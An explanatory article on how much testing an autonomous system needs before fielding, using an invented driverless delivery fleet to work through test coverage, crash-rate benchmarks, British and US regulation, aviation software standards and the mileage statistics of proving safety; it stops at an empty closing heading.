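# How thoroughly to test an autonomous system before fielding it

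## Why neither full proof nor easy trials will do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person controlling each step. Driverless cars are the familiar example. Others include some aircraft and weapons, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task on a computer by issuing the commands themselves. Autonomy is different from artificial intelligence. In the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is a means of doing it.

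Someone must decide when an autonomous system has been tested enough, and that decision can go wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* means passing a system that does not meet the required standard. *False rejection* means failing, or holding back, a system that does meet it. With a fixed amount of evidence, a tester can usually make one error less common only by making the other more common. More evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes time and money, and holding back a good system during that time is itself a false rejection.

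### What the operator used to supply

Engineers test an ordinary delivery van's brakes, steering and lights, but not whether it slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because the driver will do that. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, point out that military testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both on the test range and in the field. Without an operator, that common sense has to come from software, which probably still contains major bugs at the time of testing. Safety duties and risks also shift from the user to the designer, developer and tester, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

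People also make testing easier because they can cope with situations that nobody tested. Testers don't need to check whether a driver can handle a mattress in the road, even if the driver has never seen one there. Drivers do fail in odd conditions, but testers have long experience of how people fail and can allow for it. They know much less about how software fails when it has learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research corporation that advises the US Defense Department, concludes that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision.

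### Twenty delivery vehicles

An invented case shows how quickly the situations multiply. A company wants to run 20 driverless delivery vehicles in one district of a town. They carry parcels and no people, and their top speed is 25 mph. Each drives 100 miles a day, for a fleet total of 2,000 miles a day. This is a modest autonomous system because it covers few streets at low speeds.

The *operating domain*, which road standards call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the company says its vehicles should work. It covers these streets, speeds up to 25 mph, and whatever weather and traffic the company specifies. A *scenario* is a described sequence of events that the testers present to the vehicle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. *Coverage* is the share of relevant situations, or combinations of conditions, that the tests have included.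 *Stress* is how much harder the testers make conditions than in ordinary operation, for instance by having the pedestrian step out later than usual.

Suppose the team lists eight conditions that might change what the vehicle ought to do, and allows each of them only four values.

| Condition | Four values |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
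| Street layout | straight, bend, junction with signals, junction without |
| Vehicle speed | 10, 15, 20, 25 mph |
| Parked vehicles | none, one side, both sides, double-parked |
| Other road user | adult on foot, child on foot, cyclist, car |
| Where that road user comes from | left, right, ahead, behind |
| Load | empty, one-third full, two-thirds full, full |

There are four to the eighth power, or 65,536, combinations. At ten minutes each on a test track, including reset time, testing them all would take 655,360 minutes, or about 455 days without a break.

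The company could rent more track and finish the list in about 23 days with 20 vehicles on 20 tracks. But adding two more conditions with four values each, such as road surface and how dirty the sensors are, would multiply the work by 16 and bring it back to a full year. One run per combination is also weak evidence, since a vehicle that stops for the child once may still fail to stop on one run in fifty. Ten repeats of the original list on a single track would take more than twelve years.

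The list also leaves out timing and the choices other people make. At 25 mph a vehicle covers about 11 metres every second, so if a pedestrian steps off the kerb half a second later, the vehicle is between five and six metres closer. If the pedestrian can keep walking, stop, run or turn back at each of three successive moments, the original count rises 64-fold, which would take roughly 80 years of track time. That estimate covers only one road user at a time, in one district, with vehicles that never exceed 25 mph.

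Most of these combinations are uninteresting, and some are absurd. Haugh and colleagues, for example, would accept a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C. Testers have good methods for reducing the list, but each relies on an assumption about the untested combinations, and that assumption is in doubt for autonomous systems.

### A standard that nothing can meet

If nobody can test a system in every situation, one response is to require the developer to understand it well enough to show, before release, what it will do in all of them. This is possible for some narrow properties. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Haugh and colleagues give two examples of suitable properties: a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating, and the part of the software that chooses a course of action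 cannot enter an infinite loop.

They also explain why proof alone is not enough. The methods work only on systems up to a certain size, they cannot assure some of the behaviour that people want, and any later change to the system may invalidate the proof. The delivery company would meet the second limit at once. It could specify exactly that "the vehicle never exceeds 25 mph", but not, or at least not yet, that "the vehicle takes reasonable care around children". According to the Department of Defense guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. Nobody demands full understanding of human drivers either, and a driving examiner passes candidates without knowing what goes on in their heads.

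Applied strictly, the demand for full proof rules out every system complicated enough to be worth having, including the good ones. The company loses money on vehicles that stand in a garage, and its customers lose out too. If the driverless vehicles would hit fewer people than the vans they replace, some pedestrians will also be injured because of the delay. Nobody will ever be able to identify those pedestrians, so false rejection is easy to overlook. But the company cannot blame those injuries on the delay until it has evidence that its vehicles are safer than the vans.

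### Trials that a faulty system passes

The opposite failure is a set of trials that a bad system can pass. *How Much Testing is Enough? 25 Years Later* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) gives a simple example. Most roads have a kerb or a bank of earth along the edge, so the ground there is higher than the road. A system that learns from examples might therefore learn to identify a road's edge only by a rise in the ground. It would do well in tests on such roads, but could fail in service on the first road without a raised edge.

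The delivery vehicles could have this fault. The test track has kerbs, as do nearly all the streets in the district, but the council has relaid one shopping street with the roadway and pavement level. Kerb height was not among the eight conditions, so the vehicles could pass all 65,536 combinations on the track and still drive in among the shoppers. Repeating each run ten times would not help, because every repeat would have the same kerb. Wojton and colleagues list this among the statistical risks of testing as Type III risk, in which testers fail to define the conditions of use completely and so leave an important factor out of the design.

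Haugh and colleagues mention a similar case with real software, in which image-analysis systems "learned" to tell US from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. Such a system would presumably have scored very well on more test photographs with the same difference in lighting.

Shorter test lists therefore rest on a shaky assumption. Wojton and colleagues explain that standard methods of test design assume behaviour under the tested conditions will carry over to similar, untested ones. Physics gives good reason to assume this for an aircraft's lift or a gun's range. But when the basis for a system's decisions is unknown, conditions that look similar to the tester may differ in ways that change what the software does.

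Trials can also be easy because they put little stress on the system. For example, a vehicle might be tested on a dry afternoon, on an empty street, with a dummy pedestrian that crosses at a steady pace in full view. Both a good vehicle and one with poor brakes and slow perception would pass, so the result does little to tell them apart. A pass counts as evidence only to the extent that a faulty vehicle would have been likely to fail.

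Industrial statisticians call the chance of false rejection the producer's risk and the chance of false acceptance the consumer's risk. These names suit light bulbs better than delivery vehicles. The vehicle company's customer is a shop that wants its parcels moved, but the person a bad vehicle hits may be neither producer nor consumer, and never agreed to the risk. False acceptance harms that stranger first, although the company will suffer later through lawsuits and perhaps a ban. False rejection first harms the company, which is also the one pressing for a decision. If the company alone judges how much testing is enough, it will probably weigh the two errors differently from the people on the pavement.

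### "How much testing is enough?"

Military testers were arguing about this before autonomy became a concern. The Military Operations Research Society and the International Test and Evaluation Association held a symposium on the question in Williamsburg, Virginia, from 28 February to 3 March 1994. In the meeting's report, *How Much Testing Is Enough?*, Gehrig, Brown and Finfera (1994) begin with what they call the easy answer, which is that testing is enough when it has reduced the risk to a level acceptable to those responsible for using the technology. They immediately ask who is responsible, and their candidates include the tester, the contractor, the programme manager, the user, Congress, the media and the taxpayer. They also ask whether risk really determines when testing stops, or whether it just stops when the money or the time runs out.

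Rear Admiral George Strohsahl, who commanded the Naval Air Warfare Center, proposed renaming the event "How much risk are we willing to accept?" That is a better question, but it did not justify easy trials. The panel's discussion showed that programme managers can always say where the risk lies but not how to recognise an acceptable level of it. Lieutenant General William Forster had a different complaint, that independent evaluators could set the scope of a test without having to find the money for it.

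The symposium also heard from a committee that had surveyed 102 users of test data, from soldiers to manufacturers. The committee had reviewed the governing directives and found none that specified who decides how much testing is enough, with one possible exception for operational testing, so testers decided by default. It reported that testing should find the limits of a system's performance, not merely confirm that the system meets a minimum threshold.

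Duane Steffey of the National Research Council described another dispute, over the burden of proof. The usual statistical test begins from a default assumption and asks whether the data are strong enough to overturn it. When the data are too thin to do so, the default determines whether the system passes, so people argue over whether to presume it adequate or inadequate. Steffey suggested a more neutral approach based on statistical decision theory, which weighs the consequences of each choice. The symposium ended without a single answer to its question.

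Wojton and colleagues reviewed progress on the question for the Institute for Defense Analyses 25 years later. They found substantial progress in simulation, in pooling data and in statistics, which the Defense Department had taught to more than 7,300 students since 2007. Progress on the cost of testing was minimal. The armed services still had no standard way to account for what tests cost, and the benefits were mostly described in words, so analysts could not work out whether one more test was worth the money. Testers partly relied on habit instead. For instance, a common rule of thumb for reliability was to run a system for at least three times its required average time between failures, and most of those who used the rule had not consciously chosen the chances of error that came with it.

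The 1994 report does not mention autonomy or artificial intelligence. In 2019 Wojton and colleagues rated progress on both as minimal. They argue that planning a test without knowing how a system makes its decisions is like planning flight tests without understanding aerodynamics. They would start with exploratory experiments, each building on the last, to learn what the system bases its decisions on, and only then apply the usual statistical designs. But testers had no technique for deciding how much exploration was enough, so the question of how much to test also arises at this earlier stage.

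The Department of Defense (2024) has since issued a manual of procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook for developmental testing followed in September 2025. The guidebook lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the difficulties.

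## Stating what the tests must show

To make a claim that test results could contradict, the developer has to state the operating domain, the harm it will count, the comparator, and the rate or behaviour it requires. The *comparator* is the standard that the system has to match or beat, such as an average or a careful human driver. A demand that vehicles be "safe in all situations" gives a tester nothing to measure because it doesn't specify which situations count, what kind of harm would show that a vehicle had failed, or how much of that harm is too much.

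For the delivery company, the claim might look like this.

| Part | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | The named streets of one district, up to 25 mph, day and night, in dry weather or rain but not fog or snow |
| Harm counted | Any crash involving one of the vehicles in which a person is injured, whoever is at fault |
| Comparator | A careful human driver delivering parcels by van on the same streets |
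| Required rate | Fewer than one injury crash per million miles |

The rate is invented, and so is the assumption that a careful van driver here has about one injury crash per million miles. At 2,000 miles a day, the fleet covers a million miles in 500 days, so at the limit it would have an injury crash roughly every sixteen months. Some residents will think that is too many, but they now have a specific figure to dispute.

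Leaving out fog and snow halves the 65,536 combinations of conditions on the company's list. It also adds a requirement that the vehicles detect when fog sets in and stop somewhere safe. Otherwise the company could keep its claim technically true by not counting the miles driven in fog.

### What goes into the count

The measured crash rate can vary about ninefold depending on what counts as a crash. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) compares two sets of US figures. Researchers who put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 drivers recorded about 20 crashes per million miles, including low-speed bumps that did no damage. The rate in national records of crashes serious enough to report to the police is about two per million miles.

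A driverless vehicle may log every scrape, while the records for human-driven vans include only what somebody reported. A direct comparison would therefore make the driverless fleet look worse than it is. Even injury crashes are undercounted for human drivers. Goodall cites estimates that 15% of US injury crashes are never reported to the police, and that another 9% are reported but never entered in a database.

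Crash rate comparisons also depend on whether exposure is measured in miles or hours. US buses have almost twice as many police-reportable crashes per mile as cars, but fewer per hour, partly because they travel at less than half the speed. The delivery vehicles are also slow, so a national rate per mile would be a poor benchmark for them. Goodall recommends using both miles and hours, since a developer could lower its rate per mile by driving on empty motorways and its rate per hour by leaving vehicles idling in a car park.

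### Better than the average driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its vehicles with the average driver in those cities. By the company's own figures, its vehicles have 92% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Streetsblog New York City, *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*, 2026).

The average driver is a convenient benchmark but a low one. National crash rates include crashes by people who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, so a vehicle that only matches the average is, in Goodall's phrase, "somewhere between drunk and sober". He uses the camera study to estimate how often a "model" driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, would crash. Model drivers accounted for about 18.7% of driving but only 12.3% of crashes. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.66, so they crash about a third less often than drivers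 in general, or 13.5 times per million miles instead of 20.2. Goodall estimated the 18.7% from published figures on distraction.

His breakdown somewhat undercuts the phrase about drunk and sober. Counting only sober driving barely changes the rate, from 20.2 to 20.1, while counting only attentive driving lowers it to 13.5. Distraction is therefore the average driver's main fault when crashes of all kinds are counted. Drink probably matters much more in fatal crashes, but there are too few of those to affect these totals.

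Other writers would set the bar higher, and Goodall collects their proposals.

| Standard | Crashes of all kinds per million miles |
|---|---|
| Average driver | 20.2 |
| 20% safer than average | 16.2 |
| Model driver, 33% safer | 13.5 |
| "Tolerable", 80% safer | 4.0 |
| "Broadly acceptable", 99% safer | 0.2 |

The last two come from a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. They are less reliable than they look, because the researchers told respondents that US crash rates were about a quarter of the true rates. In a separate survey of 504 people, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted automated vehicles to be as safe as the best few per cent of drivers. Goodall points out that this standard may be impossible to meet. Many people never crash in their lives, so a vehicle in the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash either.

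### As good as a careful and competent driver

Great Britain has chosen a stricter standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the phrase comes from existing law on human driving. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, describe the standard as higher than the average because an average driver may be tired or distracted.

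According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and must consider it again in a yearly assessment of the self-driving fleet's performance. The Act also aims for Britain's roads to be safer with these vehicles than they would have been without them.

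That second aim takes into account the number of miles driven, which a rate per mile leaves out. The journalist David Zipper, quoted in Streetsblog New York City, warns that robotaxis may lead people to take many more car trips or give up public transport. Total injuries could then rise even if every mile became safer. The delivery company could face the same problem. If it halves the injury rate per mile but cheap delivery doubles the miles, the district has as many injuries as before.

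The government published its draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the draft's ten principles, which include predicting hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, and interacting safely with the emergency services. When a developer compares its vehicles with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances, so the delivery company couldn't use a national average that includes motorways.

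The draft relies on behaviours instead of numerical targets. The industry body techUK supports that choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* and calls the standard "a materially higher bar than the average driver". But it also asks for more guidance, understandably, since a manufacturer cannot look up how many crashes a careful and competent driver has. Goodall's model driver, with a third fewer crashes than average, is one rough numerical equivalent, but the draft does not adopt it. The department was still analysing responses in October 2026, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

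The company could also drop the comparator and promise only an *absolute rate*, which is easy to write into a permit and doesn't change when human drivers get better or worse. Without a comparator, though, people can't easily tell whether the rate is strict. For example, a limit of one injury crash per million miles is nearly three times the rate at which US cars injure pedestrians, cyclists and people in other types of vehicle (about 0.36 people per million miles, by Goodall's figures), though it may sound demanding. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since the national one leaves out people hurt in other cars and includes long stretches of road with nobody on foot. Still, the company should have to explain why its limit is so much higher.

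### When an average hides a new victim

Any overall rate, relative or absolute, can improve while one group of people becomes less safe. Goodall gives the example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. He thinks this vehicle may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.

The delivery fleet could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose that over ten million miles the old vans had ten injury crashes, eight that hurt someone in a car and two that hurt a pedestrian. Over the same distance the driverless vehicles have six, two that hurt someone in a car and four that hurt a pedestrian. Their rate of 0.6 per million miles is well within the claim, but twice as many of their crashes hurt pedestrians, who have no reason to accept that increase in exchange for the greater safety of people in cars.

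Goodall also makes a good case for one clear target. If everyone knows the number, developers can report their record in context and regulators can treat all developers alike. Principles without thresholds are easier to bend, either to let a weak system through or to block a good one. Goodall would begin with crashes of all severities, because deaths are so rare that a developer would have to drive an impractical distance to learn anything from them. But he calls this only a starting point and advises against relying on a single benchmark.

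The delivery company can meet most of both concerns by keeping its overall rate and adding a second limit, that its vehicles injure pedestrians or cyclists no more often per mile than the vans did. Similarly, under the sixth British principle, developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", although the principle doesn't define "disproportionate". The company needs more driving to measure the injury rate for each group, because each group suffers fewer injuries than the whole population.

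### A list of required behaviours

Before release, testers can check a list of required behaviours one by one, without the extensive driving needed to check a crash rate. On 10 March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US federal vehicle standards, announced that it would start writing performance requirements for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the law requires a standard containing such requirements to be practicable and objective, with tests that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies.

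*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman, July) reports an interview about the plan with NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison. The agency will first ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", the things a vehicle must be able to do in traffic, and will pair them with tests. Stopping for a school bus would be an obvious candidate, since Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to do it. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends.

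The certainty he describes extends only to the listed tests, so a manufacturer still cannot be certain that its vehicle will behave well anywhere else. The delivery vehicles that recognise a road's edge only by its kerb would pass every test unless the list included a street without kerbs. AVSC, an industry consortium, claims less in its own guide to behavioural competencies, which describes them as a "directional indication" of safety performance and a starting point for further assessment.

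So the list's value depends on how NHTSA chooses the tests. In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described ongoing research into objective methods for selecting scenarios that reflect a system's operating limits and safety needs.

The United States has also backed a different approach, voting on 24 June 2026 for a United Nations global regulation on automated driving. The draft on which NHTSA had sought comments required a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also covered the developer's safety management and monitoring after release. The manufacturer must argue that its particular vehicle is safe, which suits unusual designs better than a fixed list does but leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the argument. Two days after the vote, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate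 automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA had planned to open the public discussion of competencies in October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up of the agency's recent work, mentions proposals on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles, but no notice about competencies as of 19 November. It also lists a workshop on 1 and 2 December that will cover the regulation of automated driving. The plan therefore seems to be running late, and there is no list of competencies to test against yet.

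### Proving performance in an emergency

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary in the summer of 2026, after robotaxis stalled in the crowds on 4 July and in a power cut the previous December. He summarized his position as "Prove it before you deploy it," according to News Anyway. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* lists his four requests. Companies should demonstrate through testing that their vehicles can handle large public events, keep disabled vehicles from blocking traffic lanes, adapt routes and service in real time during emergencies, and share live operating data with the city.

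His letter exposes a gap in the delivery company's claim. A vehicle that stops in front of an ambulance without crashing adds nothing to the injury rate, even if a patient dies waiting. All 20 vehicles may also stop at once if the traffic signals lose power, and the company can learn very little about that risk from a rate per mile. It needs a separate requirement, perhaps that no vehicle blocks a lane for more than a few minutes, and a test in which the signals lose power across the whole district.

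Leaving emergencies out of the operating domain doesn't avoid the problem, because emergencies are unplanned. NHTSA similarly said that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme edge cases" in a statement that accompanied its 8 July letter to developers, and which News Anyway also quotes.

Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games, and that it would keep working with city agencies. Lurie wrote to the state partly because he has little legal power over the technology. He also backed a federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin on how driverless vehicles perform in emergencies. In late July, Pho (2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. Trevellyan (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards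 surrounding robotaxis* that the council made its call in September.

### More rigour where failure costs more

Some parts of a system deserve far more testing than others because their failure could do more harm. A failure in the braking software could kill someone, while a failure in the software that lights the parcel compartment would only make it harder for a shopkeeper to find a box. The standard DO-178C, which the US aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets the amount of work for each piece of aircraft software by the harm its failure could do.

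Engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed or malfunctioned. The worst effect determines the software's level, from E up to A, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective might be that tests cover every requirement, or that the code matches the design. At higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of the work.

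| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within a decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

The biggest jump is from level D to level C. At level D, the developer mainly tests the software against its overall requirements. At level C, the developer must also write detailed requirements for the parts of the program, trace them to the code and test the code against them.

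To illustrate the last column, suppose the delivery vehicle must brake if an object is ahead and the gap is closing, or if a sensor has failed. One test that triggers the brakes runs every statement, which would satisfy level C. Level B also needs a test in which the vehicle does not brake, making two. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same. That takes at least four tests, compared with eight for every possible combination. The extra tests matter because code that left out the check for a failed sensor could still pass the first two.

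DO-178C prescribes how carefully people must specify, build and check the software at each level, on the reasonable assumption that careful work leaves fewer dangerous mistakes. None of these levels comes with a measured failure rate for the software, so the delivery company would still need evidence from driving to support its figure of one injury crash per million miles.

### When the software has learned its behaviour

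The scheme depends on people being able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. They can't do this for a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. No line of code corresponds to "recognise a child". The code mostly multiplies and adds, and the behaviour comes from the learned numbers, which a reviewer can't read as instructions. Processing a single photograph of an empty street may run nearly every statement in the program, so a tester could report almost complete code coverage without ever showing the network a child.

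The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with *learning assurance*. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. The developer defines the learned component's own operating domain and shows that the data represent that domain and cover it well enough. The developer also keeps the final test data separate from the training data, then checks how well the trained model handles new inputs and disturbed ones. These checks are repeated after the model is installed on the hardware that will run it, since converting the model for that hardware can change its behaviour.

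For the delivery vehicles, this would mean checking how many of the training pictures showed streets without kerbs, which code coverage does not measure. But someone still has to recognise that kerbs matter. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications that build on this work. The 2024 paper covers systems that assist or work with a person, and leaves more autonomous systems, such as a driverless delivery fleet, to later guidance.

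## Calculating how much operation the claim requires

A million miles without an injury crash would not prove the delivery company's claim that it has fewer than one per million miles. A fleet that averages exactly one injury crash per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without any, and a fleet that averages two has a 14% chance.

### Miles without a crash

The calculation uses the crash rate per mile, *r*, and the *exposure*, *m*, which is the amount of operation that testers observe, here in miles. It assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is then 1 − r, and the chance of driving m miles without one is (1 − r)^m. When crashes are rare, this is almost exactly exp(−rm), or about 2.718 raised to the power −rm.

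Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence, so a fleet right at the limit should have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting exp(−rm) equal to 0.05 gives rm = 3.0, and therefore

m = 3.0 / r

Showing with 95% confidence that the injury crash rate is below one per million miles takes 3.0 million miles with no injury crash, which the fleet would need about 4.1 years to drive. The military rule of thumb, which is to test for three times the required average time between failures, matches this calculation, but it gives 95% confidence only if nothing fails during the test.

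The 95% means that a fleet at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that a fleet with a clean record meets the limit. Testers can choose other levels. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. The delivery fleet would need less than a year to finish the test at 50%, and more than six years at 99%.

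A test can allow for one crash if it runs longer. The tester adds the chance of exactly one crash, rm × exp(−rm), to the chance of none, and finds the mileage at which the total falls to 5%. This is 4.7 million miles, or 6.5 years. Allowing for two crashes requires 6.3 million miles, or 8.6 years.

The company must choose one of these tests before it starts. Suppose it plans for 3.0 million miles without a crash, but extends the test to 4.7 million after one crash and to 6.3 million after a second. A fleet whose crash rate is exactly at the limit then has three opportunities to pass, and its overall probability of passing is about 9%, nearly double the 5% that the company would be claiming.

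The required mileage also grows quickly when the claim covers a rarer harm. In the earlier example, the old vans injured a pedestrian about twice in 10 million miles. If the company promises to do no worse, it needs 15 million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which would take its fleet more than 20 years.

### A good fleet that fails and a bad one that passes

The zero-crash test limits false acceptance but not false rejection. A fleet with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles has half the crash rate the company allows. Over 3.0 million miles it will average 1.5 crashes, so its chance of having none is exp(−1.5), or 22%, and the test will reject it 78% of the time.

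A shorter test is more likely to pass a fleet that exceeds the crash limit. A fleet with two crashes per million miles, twice the limit, would average one crash in a half-million-mile test, but it has a 37% chance of finishing with none.

The table compares five tests. The good fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles and the bad fleet has 2.

| Miles driven | Crashes allowed | Good fleet fails | Fleet right at the limit passes | Bad fleet passes |
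|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0 | 22% | 61% | 37% |
| 3.0 million | 0 | 78% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3.0 million | 2 | 19% | 42% | 6% |
| 6.0 million | 5 | 8% | 45% | 2% |
| 19.4 million | 12 | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |

At 3.0 million miles, allowing two crashes instead of none passes most of the good fleets that would otherwise fail, but it also passes about 25 times as many bad ones. Changing the pass mark alone reduces one error and increases the other. Doubling the miles and allowing five crashes makes both errors less likely than allowing two crashes at 3.0 million miles.

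As the middle column shows, a test that the good fleet is likely to pass will also pass a fleet right at the limit almost half the time, because 0.5 and 1 crash per million miles are hard to tell apart on so few crashes. If the company wants 95% confidence and wants the good fleet to pass about four times in five, it needs the last test, which would take nearly 27 years.

A much safer fleet, with one injury crash every ten million miles, would pass the clean 3.0-million-mile test 74% of the time. Making its vehicles far safer than the limit would therefore help the company more than arguing over the pass mark.

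All of this driving takes place among real people, since test tracks have no ordinary traffic. Over 3.0 million miles, the bad fleet would have about six injury crashes. The test would almost certainly detect that the fleet is bad, but only by counting crashes in which people are hurt.

### Eleven billion miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths on American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They imagined a test fleet of 100 vehicles driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph, covering about 22 million miles a year. They answered three questions for each of three kinds of harm.

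| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

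The first row comes from the zero-failure formula, 3.0 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The second row needs far more driving because the tester has to see enough deaths to estimate the rate itself. The relative uncertainty of a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so an estimate within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

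For the third row, the report contains two answers about deaths, 5 billion and 11 billion miles, and both are correct. They differ in how often a fleet that really is 20% safer would succeed in showing it. The formula is

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + z) / (r₀ − r₁))²

where n is the number of miles, r₀ is the human death rate, r₁ is the rate for the safer fleet, and 1.645 is the value for 95% confidence. The last term, z, depends on the test's *power*, its chance of recognising a fleet that really is better. An even chance means z = 0 and gives 5 billion miles, so half of all such fleets would fail. Raising the chance to 80% means z = 0.842 and gives 11 billion. Anyone who quotes the smaller figure is accepting a 50% rate of false rejection, probably without knowing it.

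The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so small improvements take a very large number of miles to prove. If the vehicles were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show it.

Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these figures low. They treated the human rate as known exactly, although it is an estimate and changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994). They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release and would need other methods as well. For deaths, that is still true of any new developer. The table's injury figures are more encouraging, especially if the vehicles are much better than human drivers rather than just 20% better.

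### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem before anyone tested a robotaxi. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure when running a single copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies. Even then, judging the software from one failure would leave very large chances of both accepting unreliable software and rejecting reliable software.

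Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. The first is to track how the program improves as programmers fix its bugs, and to predict its eventual failure rate from the trend. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The second way is accelerated testing, which feeds the program inputs faster than real time. This helps only with slow systems, and flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second.

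The second way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will very rarely fail together. The method depends on that independence, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm it at such low failure rates and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

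The other standard reference is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they also accepted limits to what anyone can establish about software that needs such high dependability. Littlewood had earlier called the trend-based methods "useless in the face of such ultra-high reliability requirements", as quoted by Butler and Finelli. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels. Bishop likewise writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that this limit is too high for critical systems such as avionics.

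The delivery company's claim is much less demanding. If its vehicles average 10 mph, one injury crash per million miles is one in 100,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. At 25 mph, human drivers' death rate is about 2.7 per ten million hours, close to the range they call ultrareliability, which is below one failure per ten million hours. So the aircraft argument does not make injury claims for road vehicles untestable, but it does show why claims about deaths are much harder to test.

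### What earlier evidence can add

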